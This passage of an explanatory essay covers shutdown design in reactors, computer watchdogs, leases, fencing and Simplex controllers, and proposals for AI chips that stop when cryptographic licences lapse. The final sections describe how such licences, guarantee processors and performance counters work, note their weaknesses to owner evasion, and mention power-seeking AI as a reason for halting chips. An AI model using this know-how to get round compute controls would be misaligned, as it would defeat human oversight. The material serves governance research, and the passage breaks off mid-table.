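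The result also depended on the fuel. EBR-II used metal fuel, which conducts heat well and runs only a little hotter than the sodium around it. Oxide fuel, which most reactors use, runs much hotter inside. Uranium-238 captures fewer neutrons as it cools, so oxide fuel adds back a lot of reactivity when the power falls. The coolant has to offset this by staying hotter. In the equation, oxide fuel has a larger A. If A were equal to B, the sodium's temperature gain would settle at twice its normal value.

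### A reactor that turned down but not off

In March 2018, NASA and Los Alamos National Laboratory tested KRUSTY, a small prototype space reactor, in Nevada. The test shows the difference between limiting a reaction and stopping it. Like SNAP-10A, KRUSTY needed a reflector, so a lift table raised a sleeve of beryllium oxide around the core to start the reaction. Sodium-filled heat pipes carried the heat to two Stirling engines, which generated electricity, and to six devices that simulated more engines.

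*Results of the KRUSTY Nuclear System Test* (Poston, Gibson and colleagues, 2020) describes a 28-hour run in which the operators repeatedly changed the cooling. In the final hour they stopped the real engines and shut off the gas that cooled the imitation engines. The core warmed and expanded, more neutrons leaked out, and fission power fell from 2.75 kilowatts to 1.2 before settling at about 1.35. The highest temperature reading rose 11°C from a little over 800°C, within NASA's limit of a 50°C rise.

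But the reaction continued. About 1.35 kilowatts of heat was still leaking through the insulation and idle equipment, and the core kept producing enough to replace it. The feedback worked like a thermostat, holding the core near a set temperature by adjusting the power to match the heat loss.

An earlier step in the test shows why the feedback that regulates a reactor's temperature is a poor way to shut it off. The operators lowered the reflector by half a millimetre, which removed about 5.5 cents of reactivity. Power dropped sharply, to about 1.3 kilowatts, but the core then cooled and contracted, fewer neutrons escaped, and the power recovered. In the end, the core was only about 29°C cooler and produced slightly less power. Each degree of cooling had returned about 0.2 cents of reactivity. If that rate held from 800°C to room temperature, cooling would return about $1.56, so a device meant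 to stop such a reactor permanently would have to remove more than that.

At the end of the KRUSTY run, an operator pressed a red button, the table dropped the reflector, and the core became deeply subcritical.

### The heat that remains

The radioactive fragments of split nuclei keep producing heat, called decay heat, after fission stops. Some fragments last less than a second and others for years, so the heat falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Neither inserting a control rod nor removing a reflector affects it.

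Sumner and Wei give estimates for an EBR-II test in June 1984, in which the operators scrammed the reactor and cut power to the pumps at the same moment:

| Time after shutdown | Fission power (MW) | Decay heat (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.93 | 3.36 |
| 1 second | 8.24 | 3.12 |
| 10 seconds | 3.23 | 2.33 |
| 1 minute | 0.66 | 1.52 |
| 5 minutes | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 15 minutes | 0.07 | 0.63 |

Decay heat began at about 6% of total power and exceeded the heat from fission after roughly 20 seconds. Hot sodium rose from the core, cooled in the heat exchanger and sank again. This natural circulation carried the decay heat away without pumps.

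Decay heat matters much less in a small reactor. Poston and colleagues estimate that KRUSTY was producing about 80 watts of it when the reflector dropped. Over the next 59 hours, decay heat added less than a megajoule, compared with about 12 megajoules already stored in the hot metal. SNAP-10A was also small enough for its structure to shed decay heat into space.

At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, decay heat destroyed three reactors that had already shut down. When an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, control rods entered the three running reactors and stopped the chain reactions as designed. The earthquake also cut off grid power, so diesel generators started up to run the cooling systems. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Over the next few days, cooling failed at the three reactors, their fuel melted, and hydrogen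 from the overheated cores exploded in the buildings.

The two larger reactors had each been producing about 2,400 megawatts of heat. A reactor that has run for months still produces about 0.5% of its full power a day after shutdown, which is 12 megawatts for each of these. That is enough to boil away nearly 20 tonnes of water an hour. Without fresh water, the water level was bound to drop below the top of the fuel eventually, even though fission had stopped days earlier.

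One of the three reactors, Unit 1, had a largely passive cooling system. Steam could rise into pipes that ran through tanks of cold water, condense there and flow back down to the reactor by gravity. The system needed no pump, but its valves had to be open. Operators had been opening and closing one valve to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, and it was closed when the tsunami arrived. When battery power was lost, the plant's control logic also signalled other valves to close, as it would for a broken pipe. This was fail-safe against a leak, but in a blackout it helped cut off the cooling, and the system removed little heat after that.

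### Cooling without pumps

Gas-cooled reactors with heat-resistant fuel can shed decay heat through their own structure. China's HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in Shandong province, has two such reactors that together drive a 200-megawatt turbine. Their fuel is tiny coated particles embedded in graphite balls, and helium carries away the heat. The cores are large for the power they produce, so if the helium stops circulating, the heat can spread slowly through the graphite to the reactor wall and then to the surroundings.

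In August and September 2023, engineers switched off the helium circulator and the water pump on each reactor in turn. NucNet reports that temperatures stabilized within 36 hours. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* calls this the first demonstration that a commercial-scale reactor of this type could lose its decay heat without active intervention.

The tests showed less about how to stop a chain reaction. In the first one, switching off the equipment triggered an emergency signal, and control rods dropped into the core. The rods ended the fission, so the passive part of the demonstration was the cooling. Coverage often called the plant "inherently safe" or "meltdown-proof". The German nuclear safety organisation GRS says more narrowly that the HTR-PM has inherently safe characteristics but is not an inherently safe reactor. This agrees with the IAEA's 1991 advice, since the plant still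 contains fission products.

In a harder test, operators of Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor stopped the helium circulators with the control rods disabled, both at 9 megawatts of heat and at the full 30 megawatts. As the core grew hotter, the fuel absorbed more neutrons without splitting, and the power fell by itself. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency reports that the fuel never exceeded its design limit of 1,600°C.

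According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Loss of Forced Coolant (LOFC) Joint Project extended to 2027*, the reactor went critical again in these tests before it stabilized. This is expected when only the reactor's own heat is suppressing fission. As the core cools, reactivity returns and a small amount of fission resumes, which warms the core until the heat it produces balances the heat it loses. The reactor is still on in this state, though it is safe as long as heat can escape.

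### Breakers that did not open

In February 1983, a widely used fail-safe design failed twice in four days at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Like the rods at the Idaho research reactor, the reactor's control rods needed electricity to stay above the core. The current passed through two circuit breakers, one after the other, so opening either one would drop the rods. Each breaker had an attachment designed to open it when a small coil lost its voltage. The plant's protection system could therefore shut down the reactor by removing that voltage, and a power failure in the coil's circuit would do the same.

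On 25 February, with the reactor at 12% power, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system removed the voltage, but neither breaker opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand. One account from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, puts this 25 seconds later, while NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) puts it about 30 seconds later. The latches in both attachments had jammed, which NRC's *Issue 75 Generic Implications ATWS Events Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes to excessive wear from improper maintenance.

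The same thing had happened on 22 February, when the reactor was at 20% power. An operator had also tripped the reactor manually then, and the investigation focused on why. Instruments and computer data showed that the breakers had not opened automatically, but the staff missed this and restarted the plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* puts the fine at $850,000, the regulator's largest up to that time.

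At the Idaho reactor in 2008, one rod stuck even though the current had stopped. At Salem, the trigger failed to cut the current holding up the rods, which were otherwise free to fall.

Salem was also a common-cause failure. Two breakers in series protect against a random fault in one, but these had the same design and the same poor maintenance. Engineers later gave the breakers a second automatic trip mechanism, which, according to the NRC, works by energizing a coil instead of cutting its power. This mechanism would not work in a power failure, but it is a valuable addition to the original because a jammed latch in one need not affect the other.

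### Satellites that came back

The Soviet Union launched more than 30 radar satellites, powered by small reactors, to track ships. The radar worked best close to the Earth, so the satellites flew only about 250 kilometres up, where the thin air would drag them down within months. SNAP-10A started in an orbit that would last thousands of years. At the end of a Soviet mission, the reactor was supposed to separate and fire a rocket to reach an orbit roughly 900 to 1,000 kilometres up, where it would stay for centuries while its fission products decayed.

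This meant that the satellite had to perform a maneuver to reach its safe state. Operators lost control of Kosmos 954 within months of its launch in September 1977, and the boost never took place. On 24 January 1978 the satellite broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris along a path about 600 kilometres long. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars toward the search and cleanup, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. Stopping the chain reaction could not have prevented the contamination, because the fission products were already in the fuel.

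Soviet engineers then added a backup in case the boost failed. It pushed the fuel out of the reactor vessel so that the fuel would burn up and disperse high in the atmosphere instead of reaching the ground in pieces. Kosmos 1402 failed to boost its reactor at the end of 1982, and the core separated from the rest of the satellite. The main body fell over the Indian Ocean in January 1983, and the core burned up over the South Atlantic two weeks later. The backup reduced the harm by keeping large radioactive fragments off the ground, but it still spread radioactive material through the upper air.

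Controllers lost contact with Kosmos 1900 in April 1988 and could no longer command it to boost its reactor to a higher orbit. At the end of September, with re-entry only days away, an automatic system separated the reactor and raised it to about 720 kilometres, lower than planned but high enough to keep it in orbit for a very long time.

Even when the new device worked as intended, it created lasting space debris, because ejecting the fuel in the disposal orbit opened the cooling system and released droplets of sodium-potassium alloy.

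### Weak forces and the conditions for success

The forces that drive passive systems are often weak. In EBR-II, the heat exchanger's inlet was about 5.5 metres above the reactor's. Sodium's density falls by about 0.24 kilograms per cubic metre for each degree it warms. If the sodium rising from the core were 100°C hotter than the sodium sinking back to it, the difference in weight over that height would produce a pressure of about 1,300 pascals (24 × 9.8 × 5.5). At full flow, the main pumps maintained about 240,000 pascals across the core, nearly 200 times as much.

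Because so little force drives natural circulation, trapped gas, a slightly rougher pipe or warmer surroundings than expected can slow it. The system may then remove too little heat even though every part is intact, which reliability engineers call a functional failure. The likelihood of this is harder to estimate than that of a pump breaking, because engineers can't simply count how often similar parts have broken. They usually run a computer model many times under slightly different conditions and count how often the temperature goes too high, so the estimate depends on how well the model represents the plant.

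Even the well-planned KRUSTY test produced surprises of this kind. At steady power, the reactor passively lost about 750 watts of heat, while Poston and colleagues had expected about 400. During startup, the temperature of one heat pipe swung by as much as 30°C every half minute, probably because the sodium at its far end was too cold and thick to flow back to the core until enough heat had built up behind it. Neither problem endangered the reactor, which had ample margin, but similar errors could matter in a design with less.

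Active and passive systems achieve reliability in different ways, according to *The Experimental Breeder Reactor II Inherent Shutdown and Heat Removal Tests* (Planchon, Singer and colleagues, 1985). Active systems need duplicate equipment, with varied designs and kept separate, which eventually makes a plant complicated to build and maintain. Passive features depend on good design, sound test data and careful manufacture, and mistakes in these may stay hidden until someone tests the whole system.

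EBR-II's engineers could test the whole system because they understood the physics and had only a few quantities to track. Before the main tests, they changed the flow and the inlet temperature by small amounts, measured how the power responded, and used the results to check their model. They ran 19 loss-of-flow tests, starting at about 17% power, and compared each result with the prediction before going on to the next. For two kinds of accident, the 1986 full-power tests on the reactor itself answered the objection that nobody could prove inherent safety directly without risking serious damage to a reactor. This was possible partly because the reactor would respond to the same temperatures in the same way each time.

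A passive shutdown also has to last. The EBR-II core was subcritical only while it stayed hot. If the tank had cooled by 45°C, the lost reactivity would have come back, so the operators finished the loss-of-flow test by scramming the reactor.

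## How have engineers built shutdown into computer systems?

Engineers have several ways of stopping a computer without help from the program that has failed. A watchdog timer resets a processor whose software has stopped reporting. A lease gives a machine a right that expires unless the machine renews it. Fencing lets a healthy server cut the power to an unresponsive one. When a nuclear reactor's protection system runs on software, one programming error can disable every copy of the system at once. Sizewell B, a British reactor, therefore has a second protection system that contains no software.

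### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a countdown circuit attached to a processor. It works in four steps:

1. The timer starts counting down from a fixed interval, perhaps one second.
2. While the software runs normally, it signals the timer before the interval ends, and the count starts again. Engineers call this "kicking the dog".
3. If the software freezes, the signals stop and the count reaches zero.
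4. The timer activates the processor's reset line, which restarts the processor whatever it was doing.

This is shutdown by default, like the dead man's handle on a train. But a reset processor normally starts up again, so designers must also ensure that any motors, valves or heaters it controls go to a safe state.

*Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011) describes a failure on Clementine, an American spacecraft that mapped the Moon in 1994. Its designers had left its watchdog timer off over the objections of the lead software designer. That May, the processor locked up and fired one or more thrusters. A time limit on thruster firings was part of the same software, so it froze too. Controllers on Earth spent 20 minutes sending software resets, which had no effect because the frozen processor had to carry them out. A hardware reset finally worked, but by then the spacecraft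 was spinning at 80 revolutions a minute with almost no fuel, and it never reached the asteroid that was its next target.

Even a working watchdog detects only whether the signals arrive. A crashed processor often jumps to a random point in its program and keeps executing instructions, possibly including the ones that send the signal. If a processor runs several tasks, the one that sends the signal may be the only one to survive a crash. And a program that produces wrong answers but sends its signals on time will never trigger the watchdog. Clementine's own team thought a simple watchdog might have missed the spacecraft's fault.

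Some designs make it harder for a broken program to pass as a working one. A "window" watchdog resets the processor if the program's signal comes too early or too late, since a crashed program is unlikely to send signals at the right intervals. Ganssle also recommends that software send the signal only after completing several unrelated steps in the correct order. These measures work well against random faults, but a program that ran perfectly while pursuing the wrong goal would pass all of these checks.

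Ganssle wants a watchdog to have its own clock and to be beyond the reach of the software it monitors. His advice is to "assume runaway code runs under the guidance of a malevolent deity". He once saw a crashed program override the watchdog in an industrial gauge that measured the thickness of hot steel with gamma rays. A hardware fault had crashed the gauge's software, and the watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source. But the program was still executing instructions, and it made the watchdog reopen the shutter while a company vice-president had his head in the path of the beam.

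### Leases

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed time-limited rights for workstations that share files. A workstation runs faster if it keeps its own copy of a file from a central server, but the copy may go out of date. To prevent this, the server promises not to change the file without the workstation's approval. The promise has a time limit because the server might otherwise wait forever for a reply if the workstation crashed or lost its connection.

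In Gray and Cheriton's example, a workstation fetches a program with a ten-second lease. It can reuse its copy for ten seconds without asking, then has to check with the server. When somebody installs a new version, the server first asks every leaseholder for approval. If one doesn't answer, the server waits for that lease to run out, so a failed workstation can delay the change by ten seconds at most. Gray and Cheriton describe this as "the ability to draw conclusions after a passage of time", even without communication.

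Leases can be short without adding much traffic. In a model based on measured file traffic, a ten-second lease cut checking messages by 90% compared with checking every time. Total traffic at the server was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired.

The same idea can control whether a machine runs at all. A machine might be allowed to run only while it holds a ten-minute lease, which it renews every five minutes, retrying continually if a request fails. To stop the machine, the issuer refuses to renew the lease. The machine then stops five to ten minutes after the issuer's decision, depending on how recently it last renewed, even if no message can reach it.

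Delivery delays and clock errors can lengthen that time, so Gray and Cheriton have the holder subtract an allowance for both:

usable term = granted term − delivery time − allowance for clock error

If delivery takes two seconds and the clocks may disagree by three, the machine should stop after 9 minutes and 55 seconds.

The allowance has to be large enough to cover clock error. If the machine's clock runs 1% slow, a ten-minute lease lasts about six seconds too long. At half speed, the lease lasts twenty minutes, and if the clock stops, it never expires. A fast clock in the machine only makes it stop or renew early. A fast clock at the issuer is dangerous, though a slow one is not, because it may show that the lease has ended while the machine is still running.

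A failure at the issuer has the same effect as a refusal. When an outage begins, each machine has between five and ten minutes left on its lease. An outage shorter than five minutes stops none of them, and one longer than ten minutes stops them all. If the renewal times are evenly spread, a seven-minute outage stops 40% of the machines. A single fault can therefore cause false stops across a whole data centre.

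Changing the length of the lease or how often the machine renews it gives different results:

| Lease | Renewed every | Longest run after withdrawal | Longest outage with no stops | Outage that stops every machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 55 minutes | 60 minutes |

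Renewing permission more often helps machines survive an outage without letting them run any longer after the issuer refuses to renew it. But machines that can survive an outage of nearly an hour can also run for nearly an hour, or longer, after the issuer withdraws permission.

A lease also needs something on the machine to enforce it. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee excludes certain "Byzantine" failures, in which a faulty machine behaves arbitrarily rather than failing to respond. If a machine ignores the expiry time, the lease cannot stop it, which is why proposals for AI chip licences build the check into the chip.

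### Fencing

Fencing stops a machine from outside. Pacemaker, a program that manages clusters of Linux servers, uses it when one server, or node, has to take over another's work, because a node that has stopped responding may still be running. If the network between two nodes breaks, each may treat the other as failed. Both may then run the same database and corrupt it with conflicting changes, a situation engineers call "split brain".

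To prevent this, the cluster makes sure that the silent node is off before replacing it:

1. A node stops responding, or fails to stop a service when told to.
2. A healthy node sends a command to a fence device, usually a power switch that it can control remotely.
3. The device cuts the silent node's power.
4. Another node takes over the work.

Engineers also call this STONITH, for "Shoot The Other Node In The Head". A milder version leaves the node running but cuts its access to the network or a shared disk.

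Pacemaker's manual says a fence device must not rely on its target working properly. A device that logs into a node and tells it to shut down may be suitable for testing, it says, "but never for production". Clementine's controllers had the same problem with their software resets. The fence device also needs a network separate from the cluster's, or one network fault could both isolate a node and block the command to cut its power.

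At least one fence device must have a different power supply from the server it switches off. Many servers contain a small controller that can switch them off remotely, but if the server loses power, the controller may lose it too. The other nodes then get no response from either and cannot determine whether the server is off or running but unreachable.

Fencing, which shuts a machine down on command, can be combined with a lease, which stops a machine by default. Pacemaker, for example, lets administrators make a service depend on a permission called a ticket and have the node fenced if the ticket is lost.

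Fencing can also stop healthy machines. In a two-node cluster, a broken network link could lead each node to cut the other's power at the same moment, leaving neither running. Administrators can prevent this by giving the two nodes different delays, so that one acts first.

### The same bug in every copy

A reactor protection system compares measurements such as temperature and pressure with set limits and shuts the reactor down when a reading crosses one. Older systems use relays and analog circuits, while many newer ones use software. Both kinds typically have several redundant channels and stop the reactor when enough of them detect a reading past its limit.

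Redundancy works well against random breakdowns. If each of four independent channels fails once in 1,000 demands, all four will fail together about once in a trillion demands. But suppose the channels run identical software with a bug, and one demand in 100,000 produces the combination of readings that triggers it. All four receive much the same readings and execute the same instructions, so they all fail together once in 100,000 demands, and adding a fifth identical channel would not help. This is a common-cause failure, like the jammed breakers at Salem, but it can happen without wear or poor maintenance.

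The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviews of digital systems, lists several sources of common-cause failures, including identical software, identical requirements or designs, and unexpected interactions between connected systems. Testing cannot rule out these failures except in fairly simple digital systems, because more complex ones have too many ways to fail. A shared bug can also trigger a shutdown when none is needed.

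One response is to write the software twice. NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* describes the two computer-based shutdown systems at Canada's Darlington plant. Separate teams developed them on computers from different manufacturers, one mainly in FORTRAN and the other in Pascal. The first system drives neutron-absorbing rods into the core with the help of springs, and the second injects a liquid absorber. Either can stop the reactor in less than two seconds. Both still depend on software, and two different programs can share a mistake if it comes from the requirements their programmers followed.

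### Sizewell B's second system

Sizewell B, which entered commercial service in 1995, pairs a computer-based protection system with one that uses no software. The computer-based system is the primary one. It was supplied by the American company Westinghouse, runs on Intel microprocessors and covers the full range of accidents considered in the design. In 1991, a minister told Parliament that Britain's nuclear inspectorate would not allow the software to run until the operator had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

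The inspectorate also required a secondary system for faults expected more than once in a thousand years. This system uses Laddic, a British technology that performs logic by sending pulses of current through magnetic cores. Laddic had a long record in Britain's gas-cooled reactors, while experience with computer-based protection was very limited. The two systems have separate sensors and circuit breakers from different manufacturers, and the secondary has its own way of cutting power to the control rods.

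Different people built the second system with different tools, so the two systems are unlikely to contain the same design error. The difference also makes the secondary system easier to set up as fail-safe, since its modules can go to a chosen safe state when they lose power. The primary system relies on watchdog timers and self-checks to detect its own faults. NRC points out that this works only if the checks cover every fault that matters and have no faults themselves. The final link to the breakers is simpler. Unless it receives a continuous stimulus, the breakers open and the reactor shuts down.

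The simpler Laddic system protects against fewer events, and for rarer accidents the safety case relies on the primary system alone. Each of the primary system's four channels has two separate subsystems, which use different measurements to detect the same accident, so a mistake about one measurement won't necessarily disable both. But the subsystems use the same family of computers and come from the same supplier, so they differ less from each other than from the Laddic system.

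In 2010, the NRC published a study of these plants that addressed the question "how much diversity is enough?" and included a method for scoring designs. In its 2024 guidance, the agency warns that the method has not been benchmarked and should not be the only justification for a design.

### What the US regulator requires

American policy does not demand a second system like Sizewell B's in every case. The NRC's commissioners approved the current policy in May 2023, and NRC's 2024 guidance sets out its four points:

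1. The applicant must assess whether the plant has adequate defences against digital common-cause failures, in proportion to the risk.
2. It must analyze each possible failure using realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach, or both.
3. It must show that the plant can reasonably prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that the failure is not a significant risk. If a significant risk remains, the plant must have a different means of protection that is unlikely to fail for the same reason.
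4. The control room must have independent displays and manual controls for the most critical safety functions, unless the applicant can show that another approach is as safe.

The different means of protection can be an operator with a switch, if the operator has enough time to act. At Salem, operators shut down the reactor manually when the automatic trip failed. The manual controls in the fourth point may be digital rather than hardwired if the equipment is different enough from the main system.

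The main change in 2023 let applicants use risk estimates to argue that they don't need an automatic backup. This avoids spending money on equipment that would add little safety. But according to the guidance, applicants cannot use traditional design analysis to predict how likely these software failures are. They therefore need more evidence to argue that a failure is too unlikely to matter than to argue that the plant could withstand it.

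### AI in safety functions

The problem is harder with AI, because engineers did not write its rules and often cannot trace how it reaches a result. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States write in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. If a system keeps learning, evidence of its past performance can quickly become obsolete.

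The regulators sort uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts. The most demanding category covers uses where a failure would have serious consequences and a person would have too little time to check the AI's output. In these cases, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it doesn't. The regulators say that for some uses, the consequences would be so severe that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI at all.

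The document mainly suggests getting reliability from the surrounding system. An operator could pair the AI with the simplest technology that would prevent its failures from causing harm, or use conventional equipment to restrict its outputs to a safe range. The document treats human supervision as less reliable, because people who watch a system that usually works may stop checking it. It states that it is neither a requirement nor formal guidance.

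Later statements have been more encouraging about using AI, without claiming that anyone has solved the problem of proving it reliable. In October 2024, after reviewing its regulations and more than 500 guides, NRC concluded that they could generally accommodate AI, with clarification in some areas. On its AI web page, updated in November 2026, NRC now calls the technology "super intelligence", though the work described there includes tasks such as classifying event reports.

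Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) worked with industry to examine two proposed uses of AI, both involving image analysis. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which is not a formal regulatory position, found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation. The project aimed partly to support a gradual move toward uses with more autonomy and greater safety significance. But ONR reports few examples of AI in operational use at nuclear sites, particularly in safety-related functions, and suggests that extra protection may be appropriate while operators gain experience.

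### A simple controller behind a complex one

Some machines, such as aircraft in flight, cannot safely stop when their software fails. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, gives such machines a simpler controller to fall back on. It has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify;
- a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified;
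- a monitor that decides which of the two controls the machine.

The complex controller normally operates the machine. The monitor keeps checking whether the simple controller could still take over and bring the machine to safety, and switches to the simple controller before that becomes impossible.

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a barrier at 20 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 40 metres (20² ÷ (2 × 5)). But the monitor checks only every half second, and in that time the complex controller might accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared. The vehicle would then cover 10.4 metres, reach 21.5 metres per second, and need another 46.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller if the barrier is less than about 57 metres away, because waiting until 40 metres could be too late.

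With this arrangement, engineers can replace or retrain the complex controller without proving the new version safe. They still have to verify the monitor, the simple controller and the calculation of when to switch, and make sure that the sensors are reliable and that the complex controller cannot interfere with any of these. The advice from CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC to restrict an AI's outputs with conventional equipment follows similar reasoning.

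The method also requires a precise description of danger. For a vehicle, distance and speed are enough to calculate the last safe moment to switch. Engineers have no comparable calculation for an AI system that writes software or advises people, and it is often unclear what a simple, verified replacement for such a system would do.

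## Could AI chips be built to stop when permission lapses?

Engineers could probably build AI chips that stop when their permission runs out, but as of April 2026 the designs had no working prototype. Under the published proposals, a chip would need regular licences, which are cryptographic permissions that each allow a limited amount of computing. A licensed chip would stop if left alone, unlike the SNAP-10A reactor, which kept running. But the chip's shutdown would depend on its circuits, its cryptography and the issuer of its licences all working as intended. Once the reactor's reflector was gone, shutdown required only that neutrons escape into space.

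### Why not send a stop signal?

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, chips that do the necessary arithmetic much faster than ordinary processors. A government could not rely on a remote command to stop a distant accelerator, because the command would have to pass through cables and networks that the chip's owner controls, and the owner could block it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a time-limited licence, which the issuer revokes by declining to renew it.

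Cutting the connection to the licence issuer would only ensure that the chip stopped. The design in Petrie's later solo paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), relies on the same reasoning and is meant to work even for chips in unknown places, shielded from outside signals and disconnected from the internet.

The argument is sound for how the decision to stop is delivered, but it doesn't cover enforcement. Nobody can intercept a refusal to renew permission, because there is no message to block, but something in the machine must still shut it down when the permission expires.

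### A licence, step by step

Petrie's design places thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across an accelerator. Each block performs a simple operation that the chip needs, and each keeps its own count of how many more times it may do so. It works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero.
2. Each block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The chip collects the nonces, and its owner normally passes them to the issuer.
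3. The issuer decides whether the chip may continue. If so, it signs each nonce with a secret key, and the signed reply is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. This key can confirm a signature but cannot create one, so the chip holds no secret that would let anyone issue licences.
5. If the signature is valid and matches the nonce, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
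6. Every time the block performs its operation, the allowance falls by one.
7. At zero, the block stops performing the operation until a new licence arrives.

A block's operation can be very simple, such as doing some of the chip's addition, or sending data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. Because the chip's calculations pass through many such points, stopping a few blocks would make the results wrong.

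The nonce makes each licence usable only once. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years, the blocks would use about 36 trillion nonces. A new nonce would have about a one in 10²⁵ chance of matching any of them.

The allowance counts operations, not hours, so the block doesn't need a clock and avoids the danger that a slow clock poses for a lease. If a block performs its operation 1.5 billion times a second, an allowance of 130 trillion would last a day. At half that rate it would last two days, and if the chip sat idle with the power on, the allowance would not run down at all. The issuer would know how much more computing a chip could do after a refusal, but not when the chip would stop. Switching the chip off would erase any remaining allowance.

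Petrie suggests making each licence last long enough, perhaps days, for people to restore a broken connection or carry the data by hand on a storage device. But the chip could then keep running for days after the issuer decided to stop it.

Some data centres keep their computers off outside networks, and their operators may worry that other data could leave along with the nonces. Petrie puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes. At 16 bytes per nonce, that would cover only about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. Either amount is tiny compared with the files that hold an AI model.

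The design's stated purpose is to prevent people from using 10,000 or more chips without authorization, including stolen or diverted chips. It addresses uncooperative AI systems less directly. Petrie imagines a leading AI company discovering that a common way of developing AI produces systems that seek power, in which case governments might want to halt many chips quickly. A lapsed licence would stop whatever those chips were doing, because a block counts operations regardless of which program they belong to. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or tasks to future work.

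### Ten thousand blocks on one chip

The blocks would take up very little of the chip. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million. That is 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, and 0.2% of the 208 billion in Nvidia's later Blackwell chips.

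The blocks' share of transistors only roughly indicates their share of the chip's area, because designers pack memory more tightly than logic and the blocks also need wiring. But even if they took up twice that share, they would cover about 1% of an H100. Fitting them into the layout without slowing the chip may be harder. Petrie proposes putting them on signal paths that can tolerate a small delay, and acknowledges that they could complicate the physical design.

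SNAP-10A's release devices all depended on one band, but the chip has no equivalent part. It has so many blocks that if a few hundred failed to stop when their allowance ran out, thousands of others would still spoil the calculation.

The same arrangement makes false stops more likely. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly stopping in a given year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one false stop that year. Petrie expects manufacturers to control these failures with the methods they already use for the many other standard circuits on a chip.

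Copying a circuit 10,000 times also copies any mistake in it, as with the identical software channels in a reactor protection system. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs. Some blocks could use different signature methods, including ones meant to withstand quantum computers. Others could replace random nonces with a permanent counter, or do without cryptography and check licences against a long secret that the issuer also holds.

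This resembles the pairing of computers and magnetic logic at Sizewell B, and it has a similar drawback. A flaw in one design would no longer let the whole chip run without permission, but it could still wrongly stop the whole chip. Every design would also depend on licences from an issuer, so using different designs on the chip would not protect against a failure at the issuer.

### One processor in a sealed case

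In work commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would put enforcement in a single chip called the guarantee processor. This chip would sit beside the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure and could access all the data and instructions passing in and out. One guarantee processor could also manage several accelerators.

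Because the guarantee processor can examine the work, it could require a licence only for certain actions, such as a very large training run. It could also require a software update every three months or so and block the accelerator if the update didn't arrive. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could optionally blow microscopic fuses to disable the accelerator permanently.

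An accelerator need not stop completely when its licence expires. Petrie and colleagues describe a "baseline ruleset" that would always allow some computing, such as work on a cluster of chips too small to be dangerous, or specific tasks the authorities had approved in advance. They compare it to a bill of rights for chip owners. But owners would have little reason to install a stricter version later, so any mistake in the baseline could be permanent.

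More detailed rules also require the device to make finer distinctions. A guarantee processor might detect that a model is searching software for security flaws, but it cannot determine whether the user intends to repair or exploit them. The simpler security blocks avoid this problem because they don't distinguish between uses.

A cheaper approach would adapt hardware that chips already contain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from the research organization RAND in which an accelerator whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal performance. A day's work would then take more than three months. There is a commercial precedent, since Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Nvidia's H100 chip also has counters that record how many calculations it performs, although Nvidia built them to find faults, not to enforce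 rules.

Ansari compares the three approaches. Security blocks are stronger because there are many of them, but no single sealed boundary protects them all. A guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but the whole scheme depends on it, and nobody has published how much checking all the chip's traffic would slow it down. Existing counters would be the quickest to use but the weakest against an owner determined to evade them. Ansari favours the counters for regulation within a country, where data centres cooperate, and sealed processors for agreements between countries that do not trust each other.

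### What plays the part of the reflector?

In Petrie's design, the operations inside the security blocks are most like SNAP-10A's reflector. The accelerator could not produce correct results without them, just as the reactor core could not stay critical without the reflector.

| Part of the shutdown | SNAP-10A | Chip with security blocks | What the chip's version depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
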